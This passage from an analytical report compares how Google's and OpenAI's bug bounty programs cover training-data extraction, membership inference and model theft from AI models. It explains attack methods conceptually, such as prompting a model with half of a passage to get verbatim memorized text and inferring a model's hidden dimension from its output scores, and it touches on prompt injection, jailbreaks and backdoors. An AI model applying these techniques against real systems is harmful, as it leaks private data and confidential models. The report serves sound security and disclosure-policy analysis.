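# AI bug bounty programs and their coverage of training-data extraction and model theft

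## What bug bounties pay for, and what extraction and theft mean

A bug bounty program, or vulnerability reward program (VRP), is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws that meet its published rules. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla run such programs, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have launched new ones in the last several years as AI systems grew, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Participants include full-time bug hunters, employees of other firms and some academics. In 2023, Google paid 632 participants in 68 countries.

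A bug bounty program's scope is the set of products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports or pays. In ordinary software, familiar flaws include bugs that let a stranger run code on a company's servers or read its database. A large AI model can also have less familiar flaws. It may reproduce a private document from its training data, reveal facts about its own construction, or produce instructions that its developer meant it to refuse. Companies disagree about which of these belong in a bounty program, and imprecise use of a few terms makes the disagreement harder to follow.

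### From report to payment

A bounty report has a title, a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real bounties, describes a report of a bug that let a user delete any organization's project. The reporter named the file and the lines of code at fault, then listed the steps, starting with creating two user accounts.

The company's engineers then triage the report, sorting it by urgency and deciding whether it describes a security problem. Google receives around 200 reports a week, according to its *Frequently asked questions* for bug hunters. The first sorting takes up to a few days. An engineer then tries to reproduce the problem and judge its impact, which can take two weeks. Triage can take much longer at other companies. Reports are often unclear or incomplete, and the correspondence about them can run for weeks or months.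 Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google never lead to a bug that a product team has to fix.

When the engineer confirms a report, they file a bug with the product team and a panel votes on the reward, usually within two or three weeks. The panel can still decide that the report is out of scope, that the product is working as intended, or that someone else reported the problem first. Duplicates usually earn nothing, though Google may pay for one that significantly improves the fix or speeds it up, according to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*. Google also closes reports of problems that its own staff had already found, which reporters can't know in advance.

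The reward amount depends partly on a published table. Some companies also publish a severity classification, which ranks kinds of flaw by how much damage they can do. The amounts in Google's reward tables are maximums, and reviewers adjust them based on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is.

Publication is supposed to follow the fix. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed or customary delay. An embargo is the period in which the finder agrees to stay silent. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the handling of software flaws since 1988, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Programs handle publication very differently. Google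 automatically opens reports about its Chrome browser to the public 14 weeks after the fix. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, tells researchers in its *Post-Submission Guide* to get the program's approval before they publish anything, including reports the program closed as duplicates or as not applicable.

A company can run nearly all of this without paying anyone, through a vulnerability disclosure program, which typically offers thanks and recognition instead of money. HackerOne says the program's policy should include a statement of purpose, a scope, reporting instructions, an explanation of how the company will evaluate reports, and a safe harbor. The safe harbor is the company's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. It covers only the company that makes it, and GitHub, for example, warns researchers that its own promise cannot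 bind third parties. The promise matters more than usual for AI research because the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibit much outside safety testing, as Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) has pointed out.

### Reciting a letter, or only recognizing it

Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text or images that it memorized from its training data. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering it.

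Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord to explain that she has lost her job and owes three months' rent, and a copy of the letter ends up in a model's training data. Extraction occurs if a stranger types the opening line and the model continues with the rest, word for word, including the sum she owes. Even if the model never recites the letter, a stranger who already has a copy can measure how probable the model rates its wording. If the probability is far higher than for similar letters, he can conclude that this one was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it gives him no text from the letter that he didn't already have.

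An attacker who learns only that a person's record was in the training data may still have learned something harmful. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a system trained on records of loan defaults, where the presence of a person's record reveals something about that person's finances. The guide also describes the usual method, in which the attacker trains "shadow" models on data he controls, so that he knows which records each model was trained on. He learns how a model's behavior differs between records it was trained on and records it was not, then looks for the same difference in the target model.

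A membership inference attack produces a statistical guess about whether a sample was in a model's training data, and often a poor one. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports a test on a small language model trained on about 7 million samples. Of the 1,000 samples that a strong attack marked most confidently as training data, 287 were not in the training set.

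Extraction gives firmer evidence, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long and unusual passage by chance. A common test splits a passage from the training data in two, prompts the model with the first part and checks whether it produces the second part exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that it will. They use 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, then multiply together the model's probabilities for each successive token of the target. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the product over 50 tokens is only about 0.5%. Memorized text scores far higher than would be expected of ordinary prose. Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has released, had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*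 so thoroughly that the researchers could generate nearly the whole book from its first few words.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if a prompt has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it, or about one success per thousand attempts. That threshold is sensible for science but poorly suited to a bounty process in which an engineer follows the reporter's steps and expects to see the problem. An engineer who tried a prompt at that threshold ten times would most likely see nothing.

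Training-data extraction and membership inference are different findings, but they are easy to confuse because they can be part of the same attack. In one well-known kind of extraction attack, the attacker generates a large amount of text and then uses membership inference to pick out the parts that came from the training data. Google (2023) described training-data extraction as "also called membership inference" in its bounty criteria for AI products. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also classes training-data extraction as a form of *model* extraction, on the grounds that the data are part of what the model contains. Readers of bounty rules therefore have to check each time whether "extraction" refers to the data or to the model.

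### How much of a model a thief can take

Model theft means obtaining all or part of a confidential model's weights or architecture, or building a copy that behaves like the model. The weights are the numbers set during training, and the architecture is the arrangement of layers that uses them.

Exact extraction recovers the true weights or architecture. Researchers have come close with small, simple networks whose output is made of straight-line pieces, because the bends between the pieces reveal the weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites near-exact reconstruction of such networks from a few thousand queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why none of the earlier methods worked on large language models: these models take words as input, so an attacker cannot make tiny changes to the input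 and measure how the output changes; they contain components that the methods cannot handle; they are orders of magnitude larger; and they return numbers of limited precision.

Partial extraction recovers some facts about a model, such as one layer's weights or an internal dimension. It can work through ordinary queries because of how a language model chooses the next token. The model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, which might have 32,000 entries. It gets those scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 4,096, by a fixed matrix in its last layer. The length of the short list is the model's hidden dimension. Because the 32,000 scores come from only 4,096 numbers, they cannot vary freely. Collecting enough sets of scores can reveal this limit, and with it the hidden dimension, much as measuring enough points in a room can show that they all lie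 on one tabletop.

If an attacker collects a model's scores for thousands of random prompts, each new list of scores will eventually be a weighted sum of earlier lists. The number of lists needed to reach that point is the model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues checked the method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, and their estimate was off by one.

This attack does not recover the layers below the last one. The scores can be written as W·g(p), where p is the prompt, g is all the layers below the last one, and W is the last layer's matrix. Because the attacker sees only the product, he can recover W only up to an unknown square matrix G. That is, he gets W·G, which would give the same outputs if the layers below undid G. The inner workings of g stay hidden because the calculation uses only the final list of numbers that g produces. Commercial services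 do not normally reveal all the scores, but an attacker can sometimes rebuild them from partial ones.

Functional copying means training another model on a target's outputs until it behaves similarly. The copy may share no weights with the original. Researchers distinguish copying that aims only to match the target's performance on some task from copying that aims to give the same answer to every input. People often call functional copying distillation, although Kiribuchi and colleagues reserve that word for developers who copy a model with permission, usually to make a smaller one. The technique is much the same either way, and many providers' terms of service prohibit customers from using it.

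Model extraction is an unusual thing to report as a bug. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes the attack as a large number of queries that each look plausible, so the activity looks suspicious only over a stretch of traffic. No single query is the flaw, and an engineer could hardly patch the attack by stopping the model from answering questions.

The vocabulary for model theft is also unsettled. *JudgeStealer* (2026) clearly separates "functionality extraction" from "component extraction". Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, as of November 2024, defined model stealing as inferring or extracting a model's architecture or weights, but its example was a functionally equivalent copy. An older Microsoft document by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had defined it as recreating a model "by legitimately querying it". Someone who had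 copied only a model's behavior could reasonably wonder whether the finding counted under these definitions.

A thief who finds the weights on a badly secured server can download an exact copy of the entire model without querying it. The flaw is in the storage, and the company can fix it by closing off access. Microsoft's AI categories covered information that an attacker infers by using the model, while its existing rules for information disclosure covered misconfigured storage accounts.

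### Output that discloses

A model-behavior finding reports what a model says or does, without involving a break-in to the surrounding software. The typical case is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Microsoft's classification separated "content-related issues" from vulnerabilities and left them to its responsible-AI principles. When an attacker hid instructions in text that the model would read, Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability if the model then revealed another user's data, and as a content issue if the instructions only changed what the model wrote.

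Training-data extraction does not fit neatly on either side. Like a jailbreak, it happens when someone types a prompt and the model writes something it should not. But the harm in the tenant's case is that a stranger has read her letter, and security teams exist to prevent that kind of harm. Partial model theft is similar, because the attacker uses the service as any customer would and obtains something the company meant to keep secret.

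The harm also depends on the text. A model that reproduces *Harry Potter* discloses nothing confidential, though the copyright holder may object, while one that reproduces the tenant's letter breaches privacy. A triage engineer therefore cannot classify an extraction report from the technique alone and must also know where the text came from. The reporter may be unable to tell the engineer, because reporters usually cannot see the training data.

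Fixing extraction is also unlike patching software, because the memorized text sits in the model's weights. A company can train the model to refuse or filter its output, but the text is still there. *Retracing the Past* (2025) cites earlier work in which further training on public data bypassed the safety training of production models and made them recite memorized text again. Extraction resembles a jailbreak in this respect, which is probably the best argument for treating it as one. The counterargument is that leaked private data remains leaked, however difficult the fix.

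### Rules and conduct

The first question is which of these findings the companies' rules cover, and on what conditions. The second is whether coverage changes what researchers do, particularly whether they report privately or publish. A bounty might lead researchers to report privately what they would otherwise have posted online. It might also make little difference, if the people who find such things are mostly academics who intend to notify the company and publish anyway.

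Program texts can answer most of the first question. They show what a company offered on a given date, but not what it paid, since reviewers have discretion and companies change their rules. Case histories show how a vendor classified and handled a finding, but they are a skewed sample because reports that stay confidential leave no public history.

A company's records can show how the reports it receives change when rewards change. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its rewards in July 2024. But these records leave out researchers who skipped the program and posted their findings online. Surveys can reach those researchers and ask about their motives, though people are not always good judges of what would have changed their minds. Economic models predict how researchers would behave if they weighed pay, effort and risk in some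 assumed way. They can show that an effect is possible and which direction it would take, but the result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs, which are quite different for someone who wants a conference paper and someone who hunts bugs for a living.

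## Google's rules from 2023 to the present

In October 2023, Google (2023) published a table of the AI flaws it would and would not pay for. It presented the table as part of keeping the voluntary AI commitments it had made at the White House that July. It based the criteria partly on the work of its AI red team, employees who attack Google's systems to find weaknesses.

Google added these reports to its existing Abuse VRP instead of starting a separate program. The Abuse VRP pays for reports of ways to misuse a product feature at scale, such as flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews undetected. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security holes, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature the company wants to keep. Memorization has no simple patch, so it fits the description of an abuse risk fairly well.

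### The 2023 criteria

Most of the criteria depended on whether an attack could harm someone other than the user carrying it out. Google accepted prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, if the injection was invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose answers are used in decisions that directly affect victims. Getting a model to reveal its developer's opening instructions could earn a reward only if those instructions contained sensitive information. Jailbreaks and factual errors were out of scope, partly because they usually affect only the user's own session.

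For training data, Google paid for attacks that reconstructed items from the training set and leaked "sensitive, non-public information". It did not pay for recovering public or nonsensitive information. A tenant's letter would therefore qualify if it had never been made public, but a chapter of *Harry Potter* would not.

Google defined training-data extraction as reconstructing training examples verbatim, but it mistakenly added a phrase equating extraction with membership inference, which could mislead a reporter. Someone who showed only that a named person's record was in a set of loan defaults could reasonably think that Google had invited the report, and a reviewer could just as reasonably reject it. Crisp, Keller and two Google colleagues repeated the phrase that December when they restated the criteria in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (2023). The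 phrase was still in the Abuse VRP rules in March 2025.

Two further rows covered model tampering and misleading inputs. An attacker might give a model a backdoor, so that it misbehaves on a particular input, or alter its training data to influence its answers to other people. Google accepted reports of either attack only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. It accepted reports of inputs that cause a model to misclassify something if an attacker could reliably use them against a security control.

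Google paid for reports of model theft if the attacker extracted "the exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. It excluded any extraction from a model that was not confidential. It also excluded imprecise extraction, which includes copying a model's behavior without its exact architecture or weights.

It is less clear whether the rules covered the partial extraction that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. They recovered a model's hidden dimension, which is one precise fact among many about its architecture. A strict reviewer would probably have rejected the report, because "the exact architecture" most naturally means all of it. However, Google introduced the row by describing attackers who steal "details about a model", which might support a claim based on one exact detail.

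The remaining criteria applied to AI products generally. Google sent apparent copyright problems to a separate reporting channel. It excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, as well as problems it already knew about. Researchers have known for years that language models memorize text, so a reviewer might dismiss another example as a known problem, or might treat each newly leaked secret as a new problem. Google also accepted any other behavior that clearly qualified as a valid security or abuse issue, and this general clause was perhaps the best route for a serious membership inference finding.

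### What an extraction finding could earn

The Abuse VRP set its rewards by weighing an attack's impact against its probability. As of March 2025, the amounts were:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

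Impact meant the potential harm to users, including privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and on how likely the victim was to notice.

Suppose a researcher gets a Google model to recite the tenant's letter. This would violate only one person's privacy, so a reviewer would probably rate the impact as low, or as medium if the letter was damaging enough. The attacker must already know the opening line, a prerequisite that lowers the probability, but the tenant would never find out, which presumably raises it. Medium probability with low impact would earn $100 to $500, and medium on both would earn $1,337. If the reviewer rated both as low, the researcher would get credit but no money.

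A method that used a meaningless prompt to extract many strangers' private details from the model could plausibly earn the full $13,337, because the attacker would need no prior knowledge and many people would be at risk. The reward therefore depended heavily on how widely the researcher had shown the attack to work, and the obvious way to show that is to extract more people's private details.

The program's rules required researchers to target only their own accounts and never try to access anyone else's data. A researcher can test an ordinary web flaw within these rules by opening two accounts and using one to break into the other. But an extraction report qualified only if the researcher had recovered sensitive, non-public training data, which would usually belong to someone else. Researchers could search for their own private records, but they would first need some reason to think that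 Google had trained on them.

Model theft fitted the matrix even less well. Google cited its intellectual property as the reason for including it, but rated impact by harm to users, and a thief who copied a model's weights might not harm any user directly. The panel could pay more for unusually clever or severe findings, and presumably would have done so for a complete copy of a flagship model, but a researcher could not have estimated that reward from the published amounts.

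### The dedicated program of October 2025

Google moved AI reports from its Abuse VRP to a dedicated AI VRP on October 6, 2025, as vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Two Google security engineering managers admitted that the scope of the earlier rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new program covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

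Google sorts these flaws into eight categories, S1, S2 and A1 through A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, since Google combined its rewards for the two in a single table. It also sorts its products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding tool Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The third tier covers most other AI features in Google products.

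The best-paid categories, with the highest base rewards that news outlets reported at the launch, were:

| Category | What the attacker does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 (flagship), $15,000 (standard) |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 (flagship and standard) |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting code on a Google site that other users will see | $5,000 |
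| Model theft | Takes a confidential model's complete parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes lasting changes to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |

The first two rows follow SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) gives the $5,000 limit for phishing and model theft. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, repeats that limit and also applies it to context manipulation. The other three categories cover getting past access controls, using server-side features without authorization, and blocking the service for other users. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. The lowest reward is $100, according to *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward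 Program* (Miliani, 2025).

Google's definition of model theft seems to have narrowed. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, another aggregator's summary, gives the wording as "complete, confidential model parameters", and Miliani's paraphrase is close to it. In 2023 a researcher who had recovered one layer's weights exactly could at least have argued that they were "exact", but one layer is clearly not the complete model. The new wording also no longer mentions architecture, so a hidden dimension probably would not count.

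Briefly's example of model theft is an exposed Google API, an interface that programs use to communicate with Google's servers. This suggests that Google mainly has in mind a conventional security failure that lets someone take the model's parameters, rather than theft by carefully querying the model.

A single Google panel reviews each report and pays the highest reward available across the abuse and security tables. A researcher who reached a model's weights by running code on Google's servers could therefore probably claim a security reward for the break-in itself. The $5,000 limit, which looks very low for a complete copy of a leading model, would matter more to someone who obtained the weights without a break-in. Researchers have not managed to obtain a large language model's complete weights by queries alone.

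### Whether memorized data still counts

Google's 2023 rules gave training-data extraction its own row, but the later rules appear not to. SecurityWeek's account of the launch describes eight kinds of attack, which matches the number of categories, and none of them concerns training data. Google may now treat a leaked training record as sensitive data exfiltration, or it may have stopped paying for such leaks. The published accounts do not show which.

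There is a decent case for the first reading. A model that reproduces a private letter leaks sensitive information, and the attacker gets it by interacting with the model, as Google's definition of an AI issue requires. A year before the new program, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* listed "training data exfiltration" among the new classes of bug that generative AI introduced. Infosecurity Magazine also described the list of qualifying flaws as not exhaustive.

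The second reading depends mostly on the phrase "without user approval". That phrase fits an attack that tricks an AI assistant into sending out a user's email. It fits the tenant's case less well, because she may never have used a Google product, and nobody's approval was at issue when the model reproduced her letter.

Google also directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this captures details such as the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and carry out "model-wide safety training". The remedy for memorized text might well involve the same teams and kind of training, so an engineer could send an extraction report to the feedback channel in good faith.

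If Google counts training-data extraction as sensitive data exfiltration, the highest base reward for it has risen from $13,337 to $15,000. Otherwise, it may earn nothing. The first reading seems more likely for a clear leak of private records, since it would be strange for Google to pay for a leak of a user's email through an AI assistant but not for a leak of a private letter from the model itself. A researcher would still be wise to ask Google before spending months on the work.

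### Changes in 2026 and models on Google Cloud

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* credits the AI program with making scope and reward amounts clearer, and notes that the Chrome program now has reward categories for flaws in AI features. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards in May 2026 to favor flaws that automated tools struggle to find. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that by early October Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed reviewers. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company's main program will automatically publish some reports that earn large rewards, starting with those submitted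 on December 1, 2026. None of these announcements mentions a change to the AI program's coverage, so the categories of October 2025 still seem to apply.

Companies can also use Google's models through Google Cloud, which has its own bounty program. As of March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover almost any Google Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. A flaw is likely to qualify if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of that data. The rules have no category for AI flaws or model theft.

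A conventional flaw in the service that hosts a model would fit the Cloud program easily, and could pay far more than the AI program. Rewards for breaching Google Cloud's production environment reached $101,010. Extracting training data from a model fits less easily, because text that Google gathered for training is not obviously "user data" as these rules use the term.

Google's Cloud program lists a data breach between customers among its examples of serious flaws. An example would be one customer recovering patient records that a hospital had used to train a model on Google Cloud. But if the records leaked through a chatbot that the hospital had built and hosted on Google Cloud, a researcher would need the hospital's permission to test it, because Google does not authorize testing of its customers' applications.

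A researcher who chooses the wrong program should still get the reward. Google promises to pass a Cloud report to another panel if it qualifies there, so that the researcher gets the largest possible payment. This doesn't help when neither program covers the finding.

### Why require exactness and sensitivity?

Google's published criteria do not explain why stolen weights had to be exact or training data sensitive, but some of the likely reasons are practical. Google can check submitted weights against its own, whereas similarity in behavior is a matter of degree. Any customer with enough money can also train an imitation on a model's answers, so paying for imitations would reward ordinary use of the service, often without revealing anything Google could fix.

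Reviewers also struggle to reproduce findings about AI systems. Google wrote in its one-year review that its staff often can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behavior "just happens about once every hundred times". Cooper and colleagues count text as extracted even if the model produces it only once in a thousand attempts. Google could confirm an extraction report by finding a verbatim match in its training data, even if its engineers never see the model produce the passage again.

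The sensitivity test limits the number of claims. If a model has memorized most of a novel, researchers could submit hundreds of reports, each quoting a different page and none revealing a secret. The test also keeps the bounty program out of copyright disputes. Google might reasonably prefer not to pay people to gather evidence that an author could use to sue it.

Both tests leave out findings that deserve attention, because sensitivity depends on the recovered text even though the weakness is in the model. A researcher might develop an extraction method and demonstrate it only on public web pages to avoid exposing anyone. Under the 2023 criteria, her result was out of scope, even though the same method might work on private records. A less careful researcher who kept going until he found someone's medical history would have qualified. The Cloud program handles the equivalent problem better.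 It asks researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it, and the panel then works out the worst an attacker could have done.

The requirement that information be non-public could exclude many leaks of personal information, because language models learn largely from web pages, and much of the personal information on those pages was public when the developer collected it. For example, a woman's address might have appeared on a forum for a week before she had it removed. A model that still outputs the address years later harms her, but Google could say that the address was public.

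Outsiders also have trouble proving that a passage is memorized. The easiest way is to find the original online, but that tends to show that the passage is public. If they can't find it, they may be unable to show that the model didn't invent it. Google can settle the question by checking its training data, but it would have to take an unproven report seriously enough to look. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the 2025 program requires researchers to verify their own reports and demonstrate a clear threat that is in scope.

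Google's 2023 criteria accepted model extraction only if it was exact, which excluded nearly everything that outsiders had learned to do to large language models through ordinary queries. Counts of vendor policies can hide this restriction. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found nine cases in which a policy put model extraction in scope and one in which a policy excluded it. They suggest that vendors include it because their intellectual property is at risk, and quote Google's criteria as an example. But a researcher with a partial extraction would have gained little from Google's coverage.

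The case for excluding functional copies is fairly strong, but the case for excluding partial extraction is much weaker. An attack that recovers a hidden dimension depends on how much the service reveals about the model's scores, which the vendor can change. Such a finding has a specific cause and a possible fix, like an ordinary security bug, even though the attacker gets only a small part of the model.

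## OpenAI's security bounty, research-paper route and safety bounty

Google's 2023 criteria listed training-data extraction and model theft, but with conditions that excluded most of what outsiders could do. OpenAI's security bounty doesn't list either as a flaw it pays for, but a clause in its rules allows OpenAI to pay for academic papers on both subjects. In March 2026, the company opened a second bounty with a category for OpenAI's proprietary information.

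### What the security bounty pays for

OpenAI opened the program on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for other companies, manages the reports and payments. A day after the launch, Bugcrowd's page listed 14 flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023).

OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd put most findings about the model itself out of scope, with notices in capitals before and after that part warning readers not to skim it. Issues related to the content of prompts and responses earn no reward unless they have an "additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". The excluded examples include jailbreaks, malicious code that the model writes on request, and hallucinations. OpenAI directs reports of these to a feedback form because, it says, they are not discrete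 bugs that it can fix directly.

The rules on running code give some idea of what would satisfy the exception. ChatGPT is designed to run Python code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Anyone who thinks they have run code outside the sandbox must include the output of a standard command that identifies the machine. The rules list the sandbox's own output for comparison, so an engineer can check the claim quickly. In such a case, the prompt is only the means of attack, and the impact is on a server.

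The tenant's letter fits this exception much less easily. The harm lies entirely in the content of the response, and the word "additional" seems to require something more. The engineer may also have no quick way to verify that the letter is real. OpenAI lists getting the model to "pretend to give you answers to secrets" as a hallucination, and a recited letter looks just like an invented one until someone finds the original. A memorized password might fit better because it could open an in-scope service, but TechTarget reported at the launch that OpenAI also excluded attacks involving stolen or leaked credentials.

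Partial model theft has a stronger case for the security bounty. The attack by Carlini and colleagues works with random prompts, so the content of the conversation hardly matters. A researcher could report it as an information leak in OpenAI's API, and OpenAI could check the recovered numbers against the real ones. The main argument against this reading is that the rules mention the disclosure of weights only under "Model Issues", as a subject for research papers. The case for a functional copy is much weaker because it is built from the content of the model's responses.

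An unsecured server holding the model's weights would be an ordinary security flaw. The rules forbid researchers from accessing confidential OpenAI data, and if a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete any copies. A researcher who found the server would therefore have to report it without taking the model.

### A reward for a finished paper

OpenAI says it will not pay for the excluded model issues, but in a small number of cases it "may reward academic research" on training data, the disclosure of weights, model safety and "related concerns". Researchers send their papers to an email address for disclosures.

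For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI publishes a range of rewards, usually starts from Bugcrowd's public rating of flaw types, and promises a detailed explanation if it downgrades a report. Under the research clause, it lists no prices or criteria for choosing among papers and doesn't promise to explain a refusal, so a researcher can't estimate what a paper might earn or how likely it is to earn anything. The clause seems unlikely to prompt anyone to start a project, though it might persuade someone who has already finished one to send it in.

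A bounty hunter can submit a single reproducible case after an afternoon's work, but a paper usually takes months. By the time it is ready, the researchers have probably decided to publish it. If OpenAI first learns of the problem from the paper, the problem will have gone unfixed for those months. Under the general rules, researchers are supposed to report vulnerabilities promptly, but the research-paper clause leaves unclear whether an early warning would help or hurt their chance of a later reward.

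In other ways, a paper suits extraction findings better than a typical bounty does. The evidence is often statistical, and a paper can report how often a method works over many thousands of prompts. OpenAI's bounty promises credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change, and retraining a model to stop it reciting text might not count as such a change.

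The clause also covers more than Google's criteria did, at least in its subject matter. It doesn't require weights to be exact or complete, so one recovered layer would count as a disclosure of model weights. It also doesn't require training data to be sensitive or non-public, so a researcher could submit an extraction method tested only on public web pages, which Google's 2023 criteria ruled out. The wording is loose enough that it could include membership inference as research related to training data, and perhaps functional copying as a "related concern", although a functional copy discloses no weights.

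OpenAI offers legal protection for research on model issues only if it follows the policy, which tells researchers to stop testing once a vulnerability exposes someone else's data. This makes it harder to study how much private text a model has memorized, because such a study has to continue after the first private record. The safest design is probably to test on public text and argue that the method would also work on private text.

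It is unclear how often OpenAI has used the clause, if at all. Its program announcements of April 2023, March 2025 and March 2026 don't mention any award under it. Bugcrowd's count of rewarded reports might not include such awards, because papers are submitted by email.

Researchers can also apply for funding before doing the work. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) invited proposals to the company's Cybersecurity Grant Program on five priority subjects, including protecting models against "unintended exposure of private training data". In two years, the program had funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of the more than a thousand applications. OpenAI also introduced small grants of API credits for quick experiments. The wording favors defenses, so a researcher with only an attack would need to present it as a step toward a defense.

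### The current maximum, and whether the clause survives

On March 26, 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". It increased payouts again on November 2, 2026, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for an exceptional flaw is still capped at $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000.

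The bonuses multiply. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. OpenAI's example total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for a researcher in the highest loyalty tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same factors turn a $30,000 base reward into about $51,577, OpenAI's example reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The old scale would have paid $6,500 for that flaw, so ordinary rewards had apparently changed little between 2023 and the introduction of the new scale, even after the maximum rose fivefold.

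Few researchers have come close to the maximum. The program had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives an average payout of $590.95 over the latest three months. Punto Informatico reports that Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. It also gives reading users' messages as an example of what an exceptional flaw might allow, so a similar flaw could plausibly earn far more under the new scale.

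The large rewards matter for model theft mainly when it involves a break-in. A flaw that gave outsiders access to the stored weights of a flagship model would presumably count as exceptional, so its base reward could reach $100,000. News accounts of the November increase describe new amounts and bonuses but no change in how the program treats prompts and responses. If these are still excluded, someone who got the model to output private records would gain nothing from the increase.

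It is less clear whether the research-paper clause still applies. The version of the Bugcrowd rules that contains it still gives the $20,000 maximum, so that version probably predates March 2025. The email address is still in use. OpenAI (2025) gave it as a contact in a November policy on CVE IDs (reference numbers in a public catalogue of software flaws), and OpenAI lists it in its website's security contact file. But it is a general security contact, so its continued use is weak evidence that OpenAI still pays for papers. OpenAI's coordinated disclosure policy leaves the detailed rules to the bounty page and doesn't mention papers.

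OpenAI's CVE policy gives researchers another reason to write a paper, whether or not OpenAI pays for it. The policy excludes model behavior and content, and OpenAI generally won't reserve a CVE ID for a flaw on its own servers. A training-data extraction attack on ChatGPT would be unlikely to get an ID, so the paper might be the only lasting public record of who found it.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

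On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second program for problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff from both bounties triage the reports and can move them between the programs. This makes choosing the wrong program less risky, though the announcement doesn't mention transfers to the research-paper route.

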